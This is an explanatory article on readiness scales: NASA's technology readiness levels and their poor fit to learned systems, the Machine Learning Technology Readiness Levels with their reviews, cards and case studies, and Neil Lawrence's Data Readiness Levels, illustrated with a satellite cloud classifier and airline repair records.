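# Readiness levels for machine-learning systems and their data

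## What is a technology readiness level, and why does it fit learned systems badly?

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that shows how far a technology has come from a scientific idea to dependable use. At level 1, researchers have observed little more than the basic principles. At level 9, the finished system has worked on real missions. NASA devised the scale for space technology, and engineers, research funders and weapons buyers now use it well beyond that field. An evaluator assigns the level by comparing evidence from past tests with a written definition of each level.

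Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar scales for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, and for the data that supply those examples. These scales also use fixed stages but require different evidence at each one.

### Origins and spread

The TRL scale grew out of the flight readiness review, which checks that a vehicle is fit to fly. In 1969, NASA planners proposed a "technology readiness review" to determine whether the technology for a space station was advanced enough to start building one. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the later scale to that proposal. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin conceived a first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989.

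NASA's mission teams too often failed to adopt new technology that the agency's research groups produced. Managers compared successful and failed handovers and found that in the successful ones, researchers had brought their work close to flight readiness. A common scale let both sides state how close it was. Héder recounts that the 1989 version also tied the required level to the kind of part: electronic circuitry could fly at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. He finds no trace of that distinction in later uses of TRL outside space.

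John Mankins of NASA added levels 8 and 9, and the agency was using all nine by 1991. His white paper *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) gives each level a description, an example and a rough cost. Congressional auditors concluded in 1999 that immature technology made weapons programmes riskier, and the US military formally endorsed TRLs in 2001 (Department of Defense, *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook*, 2023). The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. ESA's *TRL Handbook* (2008) follows the American definitions so closely that, Héder notes, it reuses NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer. An international standard, ISO 16290, appeared in 2013, and the European space standards body ECSS (2017) based its own handbook on it. NASA still expects its programmes to assess maturity throughout a project's life and to map any other measure they use back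 to TRL.

### The nine levels

The table condenses the definitions in Mankins's paper. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts that performs the intended function but doesn't look like the final product.

| TRL | Achievement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation and report of basic principles | Scientific research |
| 2 | Formulation of a concept or application | Analysis on paper |
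| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and laboratory experiment |
| 4 | Validation of a component or breadboard | Laboratory |
| 5 | Validation of a component or breadboard | Relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstration of a system or subsystem prototype | Relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | Demonstration of a system prototype | Operational environment (for NASA, space) |
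| 8 | Completion and flight qualification of the actual system | Tests under the expected conditions |
| 9 | Successful operation of the actual system | Real missions |

The levels differ mostly in where the technology is tested. The definitions of levels 4 and 5, for example, are identical except for the test environment. The Department of Defense defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. An operational environment is the real setting. The technology being tested also becomes more complete at higher levels, which is the main difference between levels 5 and 6.

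In Mankins's first example, a new solar-cell material reaches level 5 when engineers build it into an array, connect the array to power supplies and test it in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. His second example is a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and heat, so a test in a chamber on the ground is not enough. The relevant environment is space, and level 6 requires flying a working model there.

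His examples also include software. He illustrates level 4 with tests of a "fuzzy logic" method for aircraft electronics, and level 9 with an artificial intelligence tool at work in mission control. The Department of Defense has separate definitions for software. So being software cannot be the only reason learned systems fit the scale badly.

### Why the numbers do not add up

TRL is an ordinal scale, so its numbers only rank the levels. The step from level 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 3 to 4 in time, cost or difficulty. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, remark that letters would serve just as well. They reprint a NASA dataset on how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to mature. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel between vertical and forward flight, took one year to go from level 3 to 4, 22 years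 from 5 to 6, and eight years from 6 to 7. These durations are rough, because they come from interviews after the fact, and only with people whose technologies had reached at least level 6, but they are still far too uneven to support a fixed distance between levels.

Arithmetic on the levels therefore misleads. A system with one part at level 9 and another at level 3 averages 6, exactly like a system with both parts at 6, though the immature part may keep the first system on the ground. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, tried to repair the numbers with a method that turns pairwise comparisons into values on a common scale. El-Khoury and Kenley reproduce a curve that he fitted to such values:

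adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this curve, the step from level 3 to 4 is about 0.44 and the step from 6 to 7 is about 1.52, nearly three and a half times as large. The original numbers differed from Conrow's estimates by 166% on average. El-Khoury and Kenley accept the general pattern of wider gaps near the top, but doubt that an expert can mean anything exact by calling one level two and a half times as mature as another. Maturity covers cost, schedule and performance, and a ratio would have to be a ratio of one of these. They suggest that taking the lowest level among the parts may be better than averaging. This method requires only that the levels be in order.

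### A classifier in orbit

A satellite that photographs the Earth might carry an image classifier, a program that sorts each picture into "clear" or "cloudy" so that the satellite transmits only the clear ones. To build it, engineers collect thousands of correctly labeled pictures, the training data. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write a rule for telling cloud from ground.

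The engineers keep other labelled pictures back. They use some of these, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model. The rest are the held-out test data, which they save for the end, to estimate how the chosen version will do on new pictures. (In the TRL definitions "validation" has a broader meaning: evidence that a component does its job.)

That estimate holds only for images like those in the test set, and the images may change after launch. If the lens yellows with age, the incoming images will differ from the training images, which is called data drift. If the satellite's owners decide that thin haze now counts as clear, the correct answer for the same image changes, which is called concept drift. Either kind of drift can make the classifier less accurate even if its weights stay the same.

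### Where the fit fails

Hardware engineers can usually treat a qualified design as settled. NASA qualifies a design once, however many units it builds, as long as the design does not change (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*). Under Mankins's TRL rules, a new engine for an existing launcher starts over at the appropriate level, while small fixes in the first month or so after launch belong to level 9. This works well when redesigns are rare and obvious.

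But the satellite's ground team might retrain the classifier every few months on new pictures and send up the new weights. The code and the processor stay the same, but the classifier may label the same picture differently. The definitions don't make clear whether this counts as a small fix or a new design, and a team in a hurry has a reason to call it a small fix. Browne and Bailey (2025), writing about military systems in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a model that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready" through retraining or drift.

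TRL also depends on someone being able to list the conditions of use. The Department of Defense requires a relevant environment to represent the full spectrum of intended uses. For the satellite's solar panels, engineers can list a temperature range, vacuum, a radiation dose and the vibration of launch. Héder thinks TRL suited space programmes partly because space hardly changes. The panels operate in that stable environment, but the classifier has to handle whatever passes under the camera, including snow, salt flats, sea ice, wildfire smoke and low winter sun, in combinations that nobody has written down. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same difficulty for autonomous spacecraft, which must act properly in a "wide and often poorly circumscribed range of circumstances".

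Other information technology has the same problem. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a message so that forgeries can be detected. When it appeared in the 1990s, even rich states could not attack it successfully, but by 2015 an attack cost about $100,000 in rented computing. The method stayed the same while its surroundings changed, and the TRL scale has no level for a technology that is no longer usable. Héder concludes that a level for information technology means little without a named environment and a date, and this applies to the classifier too.

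A readiness assessment also involves extending results from tested conditions to untested ones. The Department of Defense rejects one or a few demonstrations under favourable conditions, and wants a body of data or accepted theory that covers the full range of use. Critics can therefore be a little unfair to TRL, as when Browne and Bailey contrast the varied testing that AI requires with traditional exercises such as a single field demonstration. The Department does let a team test the important uses and extend the result to the others by accepted analytical techniques. This is sound for a metal bracket, since one that survives the heaviest load will normally survive lighter ones.

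Good results over desert and ocean do not imply that a cloud classifier will work over snow. Its score on held-out pictures can hide this gap because the score is an average. Suppose that one test picture in a hundred shows snow, and that the classifier calls every snow picture cloudy. This lowers the score by at most one percentage point, so the classifier could still score 98% and then discard every clear picture of northern Canada in January. Browne and Bailey say that a model might reach TRL 7, a prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution, the range of cases that its training data represent. They suggest that an AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases where a physical system might need few.

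The last mismatch is in what gets rated. In the American defence guidance, the things that can be rated are hardware, software and processes. The software definitions mention data only as material for studies and tests: synthetic at level 2, partly representative at level 3 and fully representative at level 4. This leaves out the main component of a learned system, whose behaviour comes from data and not directly from code, as Lavin and Renard (2020) stress in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. Two teams could run identical training code on two picture archives, one of which has smoke labelled as cloud. Over a forest fire, the classifier trained on the mislabelled archive would throw away the pictures that firefighters most want. An evaluator who followed the definitions could rate both classifiers without opening either archive.

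The TRL definitions don't prompt evaluators to ask about training data, so judgement helps only if they already know to ask. The Department of Defense concedes that the definitions often fail to cover every situation and tells evaluators to use judgement, so a careful one could treat data preparation as a process and rate that. Héder holds that every discipline must tailor the scale before applying it. Hardware engineers have also found problems with TRL. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) draws on interviews with staff on the hardware side of seven organisations and identifies 15 difficulties, including subjective ratings and neglect of the interfaces between parts. A scale modelled on TRL may well inherit them.

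### The new scales, 2017 to 2022

Organisations had often dealt with gaps in TRL by adding another scale beside it. Hobbs and colleagues list readiness levels for algorithms, manufacturing, human factors and commercialisation, among others. The first such scale for learned systems was for data. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed Data Readiness Levels in 2017, which place a dataset in one of three bands, from C (accessibility) through B (validity) to A (fitness for a stated purpose).

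Lavin and Renard followed in 2020 with a workshop paper on the systems themselves. They had worked in both spacecraft engineering and machine learning, and they complained that developers typically trained and tested models on a handful of curated datasets, with no safeguards for future conditions. They also thought NASA's full process was "overkill" for the field. Their leaner version runs from level 0 to level 9 and covers data pipelines as well as models and software. They expected projects to move down the scale as well as up. Lavin and a larger group published a fuller version in 2022 as Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL).

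## What must a machine-learning system show at each level?

Each MLTRL level is a stage of development with its own kind of work, and it ends with a gated review, which is a formal check the technology must pass before it moves up. A system with several parts, such as a model and a data pipeline (the programs that collect and prepare the data), takes the level of its least ready part. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines all ten levels.

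Because the review comes at the end of a stage, MLTRL levels differ slightly in meaning from NASA's. A technology at TRL 4 has already worked in a laboratory, while a model at MLTRL 4 has passed the level 3 review and its developers may still be collecting the evidence that level 4 requires.

### The levels in outline

The table condenses the 2022 definitions. A dash marks a point that they leave open.

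| Level | Work | Data | Code | Reviewers | Conditions for graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics, ideas | None yet, but some thought about how to get them | — | Head of the research team | Written hypotheses, research plan and view of the data |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on properties of the model | Representative sample, real or synthetic | Research standard: rough but organised | Research team | Rigorous experiments, whatever their results |
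| 2. Proof of principle | Development in testbeds | Public benchmarks or simulated data | — | — | Reproducible support for the earlier research claims |
| 3. System development | Rebuilding of the code | As at level 2, plus dedicated test sets | Prototype standard: clean design, tests, documentation | Applied AI staff and engineers join | Sound software practice and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration in a real scenario | Real and representative | Prototype standard | Product managers and other stakeholders join | Usefulness in at least one application, on several datasets |
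| 5. Capability | Handoff from research to product | As at level 4, with pipelines for more users | Prototype standard | Stakeholders in the product | Completion of the research checks, agreement on draft product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Software engineering for the product | Extra sources, altered and hostile inputs | Product standard: precise specifications, thorough tests | — | Code quality, product requirements, legal compliance |
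| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | Golden dataset, test cases, rules for data handling | Product standard, plus integration tests | Quality-assurance engineers take a key role | Sound data pipelines and test suites |
| 8. Mission-ready | Tests of the final form under expected conditions | Automatic logs of incoming data | Product standard | All groups of stakeholders | Evidence for every requirement, decision to deploy |
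| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Continuous logs | Product standard | Owners and stakeholders, at regular intervals | No higher level |

The 2020 workshop paper has the same ten levels but describes them in less detail. Lavin and Renard called level 0 "brainstorming" and level 8 "flight-ready". They set no separate data requirement for each level and mentioned ethics review only at level 4, where "ideally" the organisation would have one. They let an off-the-shelf model, such as an object recogniser, start at level 4, while the 2022 version suggests level 3. Under either version, few companies begin at level 0, since few do theoretical research, but a project may not skip a level once it has started.

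### From an idea to a testbed

At level 0, the only reviewer is the head of the research team, such as a doctoral student's supervisor. The work may be pure mathematics with no data.

The experiments at level 1 examine particular properties of a model and don't aim for a high score on a benchmark, a standard public test. The developers of the satellite's cloud classifier might check on a few hundred archived pictures whether a method can tell thin cloud from haze. Synthetic data is sometimes enough, for example when privacy rules would delay access to medical records by months. Collecting even a small sample also helps the team find out whether it can get the full dataset. A project can pass level 1 with disappointing results, because the reviewers judge the rigour of the experiments. The code can be rough, and Lavin and colleagues discourage complete software tests at this stage. But they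 want version numbers on code, models and datasets from the start, so that people can reproduce the results.

At level 2 the model moves into a testbed, a simulated environment or dataset that closely matches real conditions. The satellite team could paint artificial clouds of known thickness onto pictures of real landscapes. It would then know the correct answer for every picture and could concentrate on difficult cases, such as thin cloud over ice.

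The team also has to write a formal requirements document at this level. Each requirement states a single need and leaves the solution open. It comes with a verification step, which checks that the team is building the product correctly, and a validation step, which checks that it is building the right product. (This is a third sense of "validation", besides the two in the previous section.)

*Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, the scale's public repository of templates and examples, contains sample requirements for an algorithm that tunes expensive industrial processes. At level 4, one research requirement is that the algorithm run at least ten times faster than the process it tunes. Another is only that it "be useful" for adjusting the settings of other models. By level 8, the algorithm controls the angles of solar panels, and the requirements are stricter. It must take up less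 than 5% of the control software's running time and have a fallback mode for unforeseen failures. A reviewer can check the 5% limit with a timer, but almost any result could count as useful, so the value of a requirements document depends on how precisely the team words it.

Before leaving level 2, the team must back up its earlier research claims with documented, reproducible analyses. It then decides whether to build a prototype or do more research, and often splits the project to do both.

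Level 3 is mostly software engineering. Programmers rebuild the research code so that others can use and extend it, and they add tests for its parts and the connections between them. They still expect to rewrite or discard this code before the product ships. Engineers from outside the research team now join the review.

### Real data, then a handoff

At level 4 of MLTRL, simulated data are no longer enough. The team must demonstrate the technology in a real scenario, with real data that represent the intended use. Statistical evidence that synthetic data resemble real data cannot replace this demonstration. The American defence definitions for software also require representative data at this level.

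Real data are easier to recognise than representative data. An archive of a million genuine satellite pictures might contain hardly any from the Arctic winter. If the satellite has not flown yet, its team must use pictures from another satellite, whose camera may respond differently to snow. Lavin and colleagues give no test for whether data are representative, so the reviewers have to know enough about the application to notice what is missing.

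The team now measures success by precision (the share of the pictures called cloudy that really are), recall (the share of the cloudy pictures that the classifier finds) and computing costs. It should add a measure that matters to the eventual user. For a satellite's owner, this might be the number of clear pictures that the classifier throws away each day. The team also builds a first version of the pipeline that will feed live data to the model. Reviewers then examine the quality, validity and availability of the data, as well as security and privacy. Projects often pause after passing this review, to wait for money and staff or because another project absorbs the technology.

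At level 5 the technology becomes what Lavin and colleagues call a "capability". In their example, a technique that compares the views from two cameras becomes a capability when a mobile robot uses it to produce images that show how far away things are. An interdisciplinary group takes over from the researchers, who must share what they know through demonstrations, sample programs or a programming interface. The team must finish every check it planned at level 2 and draft the product requirements, which the stakeholders must agree on.

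Lavin and colleagues say that graduating from level 5 should be difficult because it commits the organisation to paying for a product. Many technologies stall here, in what managers call the "valley of death". Lavin and colleagues describe the usual industry practice as taking a pretrained model (one already trained on other data), adjusting it on the company's own data and putting it straight into use, which skips levels 5 to 7. They give no figures on how common this is.

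The model may behave the same before and after level 5, since much of the change is in who understands it and who is responsible for it. An MLTRL level therefore depends on the organisation around a model as well as the model, so if a company copied a level 6 system from another firm, the copy would not automatically be at level 6.

### Product code and integration tests

Users will run the code that comes out of level 6, so programmers write it to precise specifications and test it thoroughly. The team also has to find out how the model copes when its inputs differ from those it learned from. Lavin and colleagues list three kinds of additional data for this:

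- adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool the model;
- inputs with changes that should make no difference to the answer, such as a cloud picture shifted by a few pixels;
- data from other sources, such as a second camera.

One of their own projects, a phone app that recognises rubbish for recycling, had trouble at this level because real photographs could not cover the variety of things people throw away. The developers built a generator of synthetic images with controls for lighting, camera settings, backgrounds and object placement, then compared the synthetic images with real ones using statistical tests. Synthetic data are thus used again after level 4, to supplement real data.

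The team must also decide where the model will run. A phone or a satellite has far less computing power than a data centre, and a hospital may not allow its data to leave the building. Lavin and colleagues place this decision at level 6 because the requirements are too uncertain before then and changes become expensive afterwards. They cite the winning entry in Netflix's $1 million competition for better film recommendations, which the company never fully deployed because the engineering would have cost too much. The level 6 review must also cover legal compliance, including privacy and security rules.

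At Level 7, the team connects the model to existing systems. Lavin and colleagues warn that software engineers cannot do this safely alone because models carry hidden assumptions, so they recommend a balance of infrastructure engineers and applied AI engineers. Most of the work at this level is testing.

Some of these run the model on critical scenarios and on slices of the data. The satellite team would score snow pictures separately to expose a failure that the average score hides. The team also sets aside a "golden dataset", a fixed collection on which it scores every version of the model. If version 5 does worse than version 4 on the same pictures, the pictures can't be the cause. A fixed collection can become outdated, though. A team that keeps choosing the version with the best golden score may also end up with a model that does better on those pictures than on others.

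Metamorphic testing helps when correct labels are scarce. The tester specifies how the outputs for related inputs should compare, without needing to know the right answer for any of them. For example, a classifier that labels satellite pictures as cloudy or clear should give the same answer when a picture is rotated by 90 degrees, and adding more cloud to a cloudy picture should not change the answer to "clear". Any violation reveals an error, even on unlabelled pictures. Passing is weaker evidence, because a classifier that calls every picture cloudy would satisfy both rules. Lavin and colleagues recommend keeping a written list of such relations and checking them alongside the other tests.

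Lavin and colleagues want engineers to test the data directly instead of inferring, as they often do, that the data are sound because the model scores well. These "data intervention tests" look for faults at various points in the pipeline. The satellite team might check a supplier's pictures for swapped red and blue channels before passing them to the classifier.

All these tests address underspecification, the problem that training can produce several models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. For the level 7 review, Lavin and colleagues suggest a scorecard from Google researchers that covers data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One of its checks is that the system calculates each model input the same way in training and in live use.

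At level 8, the team tests the complete system under expected conditions. For example, in a shadow test the new model receives live data but its answers have no effect. Reviewers check every requirement and decide whether to deploy. At level 9, the team monitors the system for drift and may return parts of it to a lower level after changes or poor results.

### Reviews, cards and checklists

A gated review has three parts. The team presents its results against the requirements, the reviewers decide what happens next, and everyone discusses how the work went. The reviewers either let the technology graduate or list the specific tasks that remain, with numbers where possible. After each graduation the team spends a day or two looking back at the stage, which Lavin and colleagues say improves code and working habits.

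The panel changes from level to level because the likely mistakes differ. Researchers can spot a flawed experiment at level 1 but may know nothing about the privacy law that matters at level 6. However, no level requires a reviewer from outside the organisation. Everyone listed as an owner or reviewer on the repository's two sample cards co-wrote the 2022 article. Lavin and colleagues also let each organisation set its own pass marks, so a strict company and a lenient one could both have level 7 models of very different quality.

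Reviewers rely on a TRL Card, a document that the team starts at level 0 and extends at every level. It records the owners, reviewers, current level and versions of code, model and data. It also records what developers tend to keep in their heads, such as assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases in which the model fails. For example, the solar-panel card at level 8 records that in rare and deliberately difficult simulations, the algorithm turned half of the panels one way and half the other, then turned them all back. The developers found that a little random noise in the controls prevented this, but an engineer who joined later would probably not guess why the noise was there.

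The level 4 card for the same algorithm shows why a level number should be read with its card. The card lists results on standard benchmark functions, with thorough tests on noisy or sparse data left to later stages. These results don't meet the 2022 definitions, which require real data at level 4, so the algorithm had apparently entered the level without completing it.

Cards help only if people can understand them. The template includes a description suited to a reviewer who knows the application but not machine learning. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a different kind of card for language-model systems, acknowledges that the lawyers one such system is meant to help could not easily read its card. Lavin and colleagues think that for simple models, a card alone may be enough and the full set of levels may be "overkill".

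Every review also includes an ethics checklist, which the organisation writes for itself. The sample checklist in the repository comes from a 200-person machine-learning company with clients in health care, retail and the car industry. Some questions come before development and cover consent, data storage and possible harm to users. The team answers another 15 after development, each in a paragraph. These include whether the company can shut the software down and whether anyone has tested for different error rates among groups of users. The checklist sets no limit on such differences, so a team could report that its model makes twice as many mistakes for one group, and it would be up to the reviewers to object.

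### A formula for risk

The requirements document contains a score for each requirement:

risk = probability of failure × value

The probability lies between 0 and 1. The value is a whole number from 1 to 10 that expresses how much the component in question matters. Lavin and Renard used the same formula in 2020. These invented requirements for the cloud classifier show how it works:

| Requirement | Probability of failure | Value | Risk |
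|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of the clear pictures of snowy ground | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Sort each picture within two seconds | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Reject a damaged file of new weights | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |

The team should work on snow first, although snow has the lowest value of the three. The formula is most useful for this kind of ranking. To use it, engineers have to write down their worries about the model next to their worries about the rest of the software, where, as Lavin and colleagues note, layers of other code can hide weaknesses in the model. A uniform bias, such as guessing every probability at half its true size, does not change the ranking.

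Uneven errors in the probabilities can change the ranking. If the true probability of the snow failure is 0.10, its risk drops to 0.6 and the time limit becomes the top risk. Lavin and colleagues don't explain how to estimate the probabilities, and a team has little evidence for estimating them under conditions it has never tested.

The formula caps values at 10, which causes a more serious problem. Suppose a damaged file might put the classifier out of action for the rest of the mission, and that this would be 100 times as bad as the snow failure. On the scale that gives snow a 6, the file should have a value of 600, and its risk would be 0.02 × 600 = 12, far above the others. With the cap, the file ranks last. The formula can order failures of broadly similar severity but will understate rare disasters. Multiplication also treats a value of 10 as exactly twice a value of 5, which is the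 same mistake as averaging TRL numbers.

Scores from different projects are comparable only if the teams assign values in the same way. Lavin and colleagues set no threshold, so a reviewer cannot tell from a risk of 1.8 whether to stop the project.

### From curved geometry to brain tissue

The fullest example of a path through the levels is a project in neuropathology, the microscopic examination of brain tissue for disease, which began as theory. In *Manifolds for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection*, Naud and Lavin (2020) wanted to find abnormal images without labelled examples, since anomalies are rare and labels are costly. Their model compresses each image to a point on a kind of map and learns to rebuild the image from that point. Such maps are ordinarily flat, but Naud and Lavin also tried curved ones, including hyperbolic maps, in which the available room grows very quickly away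 from the centre. That extra room makes it easier to fit categories that keep branching into subcategories, as tissue types do. Naud and Lavin reported that the method grouped types of brain tissue without labels and picked out cancerous samples.

The work on the geometry made up MLTRL levels 0 and 1, and reviewers at those levels suggested applying it to images. At level 2, the researchers made synthetic data with specific features and checked that these appeared on the map as the theory predicted. The results justified building a prototype.

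Between levels 3 and 5 the team chose two applications, brain tissue and defects in metal surfaces. The reviews added new requirements that users see how confident the model was and that a human expert take part in each analysis. Checks on the data also raised the concern that pathologists might come to use the tool only for slides they found difficult, so the data coming back from users would no longer resemble ordinary slides. Lavin and colleagues say that bringing in domain experts this early helped them plan tests for the problem.

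*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021), the preprint of the 2022 article, includes part of the card for this "Neuropathology Copilot" at level 4. The card lists an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer and a processing time of about one second per slide on two graphics processors. The data came from an open dataset, a partner's pilot dataset and synthetic images. The tool requires a human expert, and nobody had validated it for other diseases.

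The card's most useful entry is the assumption that production images come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. With a different imaging source, the team would have to retrain the whole model, so a hospital with another make of scanner has no reason to expect an accuracy of 0.97. Without the card, a buyer could easily take that figure as a general property of the tool. The printed extract doesn't state how many slides, patients or hospitals the figure is based on, though it has a place for a link to the full reports. The card is at least partly an illustration, since the names it gives for the product's owner and reviewer, "S. Wozniak" and "S. Jobs", are evidently placeholders.

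The two applications diverged after level 5. The metal inspection tool went through levels 6 to 9 fairly smoothly. Differences between sites upset its balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the developers added a check for this to their automatic tests. Product work on the medical tool went ahead at level 6 while researchers continued to consult clinicians and improve the data processing. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool to build it into its own software. Lavin and colleagues credit the MLTRL documents with easing the transfer. They report no results from clinical use, so it is unclear from their account whether the tool helped pathologists find more cancers.

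### The evidence behind the scale

Lavin and colleagues compare MLTRL to a pilot's checklist and say that it is not an autopilot. It prompts a team to ask the necessary questions, but cannot correct biased data or make a careless team careful. They still call the approach "proven", based on case studies that they report themselves. These cover visual inspection, the recycling app, particle physics, medical diagnosis and a NASA meteor survey. None includes a comparison with a similar project that did not use the levels. Lavin and colleagues also state that they generated and analysed no datasets in the study.

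The authors were also close to the cases. Lavin conceived the scale and introduced it in the neuropathology project. Two employees of Unity, a maker of 3D software, contributed to the recycling case, which uses Unity's own image generator. People who worked on a project can describe it in detail, but they are poorly placed to judge what would have happened without their own method. All the cases are also successes, though a project that followed every level and still failed would have been at least as informative.

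The particle physics case shows the difficulty. Its team wanted to work backwards from the data that a detector records to the particle events that produced them. This meant connecting new software to a simulator with a million lines of code, which was impractical to rewrite. The team solved the problem at level 3 by intercepting the simulator's random numbers. Lavin and colleagues argue that the simulator might have become impossible to work around if MLTRL had not required the team to think about integration so early. That may be true, but a team whose whole purpose was to work with this simulator would probably have thought about integration early anyway. The project's main paper also appeared in 2019, a year before the first publication on the scale. The team may have used an unpublished version, or Lavin and colleagues may have matched the project to the levels afterwards.

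The diagnosis case, which concerns a model that reasons about causes, reads partly as an illustration. Lavin and colleagues write that such a project "would" need a certain mathematical proof to leave level 0, and they offer the case as a blueprint for similar work.

The cases show that people can apply the levels to very different kinds of work. In some, the process also revealed specific problems, such as the shortage of certain kinds of image in the recycling project. This is reasonable support for using MLTRL as a checklist, but weak support for the claim that projects using it turn out safer or more reliable than others.

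Other groups have since used similar levels, mainly to classify systems. In a Mayo Clinic Labs teaching exercise, the reader studies the documentation of a hospital's machine-learning system and should conclude that it is at MLTRL 4. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, two reviewers independently rated published studies on a nine-level scale adapted to machine learning. To reach level 6, a study needed data collected under a plan made in advance, and the reviewers chose the lower level when a report was unclear. These uses suggest that outsiders find the levels convenient for sorting systems, but they don't test whether following the levels improves a system.

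Better records alone would not settle that. *MERCI Cards* points out that a card can record what changed between versions, but only a controlled study can establish why. The same applies to TRL Cards. Lavin and colleagues suggest that organisations look for bottlenecks by comparing the time their projects spend at each level and the paths they take, but their article contains no such figures.

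## What do data readiness levels measure?

MLTRL sets data requirements for the stages of a project but leaves reviewers to judge whether a dataset meets them. Neil Lawrence's Data Readiness Levels (DRLs) rate the dataset itself. Each level has a letter for one of three bands and a number for the position within it. The levels run from C4 (worst) to A1 (best), so lower numbers are better, the reverse of TRL.

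Lawrence wrote *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) to address projects that overran because managers had not allowed time to find and clean the data. He thought this happened partly because "data" is an abstract word and people give more weight to vivid information. Labelling a dataset "C4" in a plan makes the work it still needs harder to overlook. He offered the bands as a starting point for discussion and left much of the detail open.

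### The three bands

Band C is about access. At C4, the data are what Lawrence calls "hearsay data", which someone believes exist but nobody has checked. To get out of band C, a team must confirm that someone records the data, convert them from logbooks or PDF files, collect them from wherever they are scattered, and settle any legal and ethical questions. At C1, the data are ready to load into analysis software.

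Some of these obstacles have little to do with computing. In *Narratives, Science and Data*, a university lecture, Lawrence describes an attempt to map road accidents in Kampala from handwritten police logbooks. The team had to photograph the pages and get permission from the police. It showed transcribers only part of a page at a time to protect personal details. One of the two researchers was a Kampala police officer, and the work stalled when the force moved him to another station.

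Band B measures whether the data are what people say they are. Analysts look for missing values, sensor noise, typing errors and wrong units. They also check how the data were collected and whether that introduced a bias. Some faults are typical of spreadsheets, such as a column sorted without the others or a gene name converted into a date. Data at B1 may still have faults, but the analyst knows roughly what they are.

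Band A measures how well a dataset suits a stated purpose. A dataset enters the band when someone defines a task for it. Defining the task may reveal that experts need to label the data or that the team must collect more. The dataset is ready for the task only at A1, so "band A" without a number can mean that the work has barely begun.

Lawrence defined only four levels in 2017 and has since used a fifth in his teaching:

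| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C4 | Someone believes that the data exist |
| C3, C2 | Left open |
| C1 | The data are ready to load |
| B4 | The data have just been loaded (from his later teaching) |
| B3, B2 | Left open, though B3 appears in a sample sentence |
| B1 | The analyst knows the limitations of the data |
| Rest of band A | Left open, including the number of levels |
| A1 | The data are ready for the stated task |

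The gaps between defined levels make it hard to report progress within a band. In his first case study, Lawrence converted a website of conference proceedings into a form he could analyse. He describes this as a move from C4 to C1, but C4 is for data whose existence is hearsay, and these papers were already online. They belonged somewhere between C4 and C1, where he had defined no levels.

The case is better evidence for Lawrence's point about planning. The dataset had only 3,198 entries, all electronic, and posed no privacy problems. He expected to finish in a few spare hours over a weekend, but the work took about six days. One problem was that abstracts that authors had pasted in from PDF files contained joined letters his software could not read.

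### An airline's repair records

An invented example shows what the work in each band might look like. An airline's maintenance director says the company has records of every repair since 2005.

| Position | Obstacle | How the team removes it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Nobody has checked that the records exist | An analyst visits all three hangars and finds the records, except for two lost years |
| Band C | The older records are on paper | Clerks type them into a database |
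| Band C | The entries name individual mechanics | Lawyers approve the use of code numbers in place of names |
| Band C | Each hangar has its own computer system | Programmers combine the records in one file, which brings them to C1 |
| B4 | Some repairs appear twice | Analysts find and mark the duplicates |
| Band B | Some hangars give a part's age in flying hours, others in flights | Analysts add the unit to every figure |
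| Band B | A blank "fault" box can mean "no fault" or "not inspected" | Analysts ask the mechanics and record the two meanings separately, which brings the data to B1 |
| B1 | The data have no stated purpose | The airline decides to predict which hydraulic pumps will fail in the next 100 flying hours |
| Band A | The records show when a mechanic removed a pump, but not whether it had failed | Engineers read the mechanics' notes and label each removal, which brings the data to A1 |

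Data sometimes has to go back to an earlier level. Suppose the airline later wants to combine the repair records with staff rosters. The rosters could reveal which mechanic each code number refers to, so the lawyers would have to review the combined dataset too. Lawrence makes the same point about medical data and concludes that a combined dataset needs its own assessment, even if each part has already been assessed.

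### Why band A needs a purpose

The airline replaces every pump after 5,000 flying hours. Its records can be at A1 for predicting failures under this rule but only at B1 for deciding whether pumps could safely run for 8,000 hours. More cleaning or labelling wouldn't make them useful for that decision. No pump in the records has run that long, so the airline would have to test some.

In Lawrence's example, a customer dataset is at A1 for predicting which customers will leave but at B1 for predicting who will respond to a special offer. An online guide for language projects, also called *Data Readiness Levels*, gives another example. Clean, unlabelled text on subjects of general interest might be in band A for pretraining a language model, the first and broadest stage of its training. The same text might be only in band B for training a program to pick out names of people and companies, because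 that task needs labelled text from the field where the program will work.

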